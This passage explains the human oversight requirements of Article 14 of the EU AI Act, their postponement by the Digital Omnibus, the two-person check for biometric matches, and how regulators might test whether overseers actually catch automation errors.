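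The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the possibility of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
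- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

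Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Separate checks prevent one person from copying the other, but two similar faces can still fool both people. If each person wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 1% would get past both, but if they were fooled by the same matches, the full 10% would.

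For other systems, Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and someone who is aware of automation bias can still miss an error. For example, warning the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment about automation bias wouldn't have given them the current vaccination guidance.

Much will therefore depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes options that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A hospital could pass a checklist by training its staff about automation bias and giving them a button to reject drafts, even if they missed most of the serious errors. Deliberately adding errors to the drafts would show how many the staff catch.

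Regulators will also have to decide who is responsible when the catch rate is low. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. For example, a provider can put a warning next to every draft, but a hospital using the system decides how many drafts each doctor must check in an hour.
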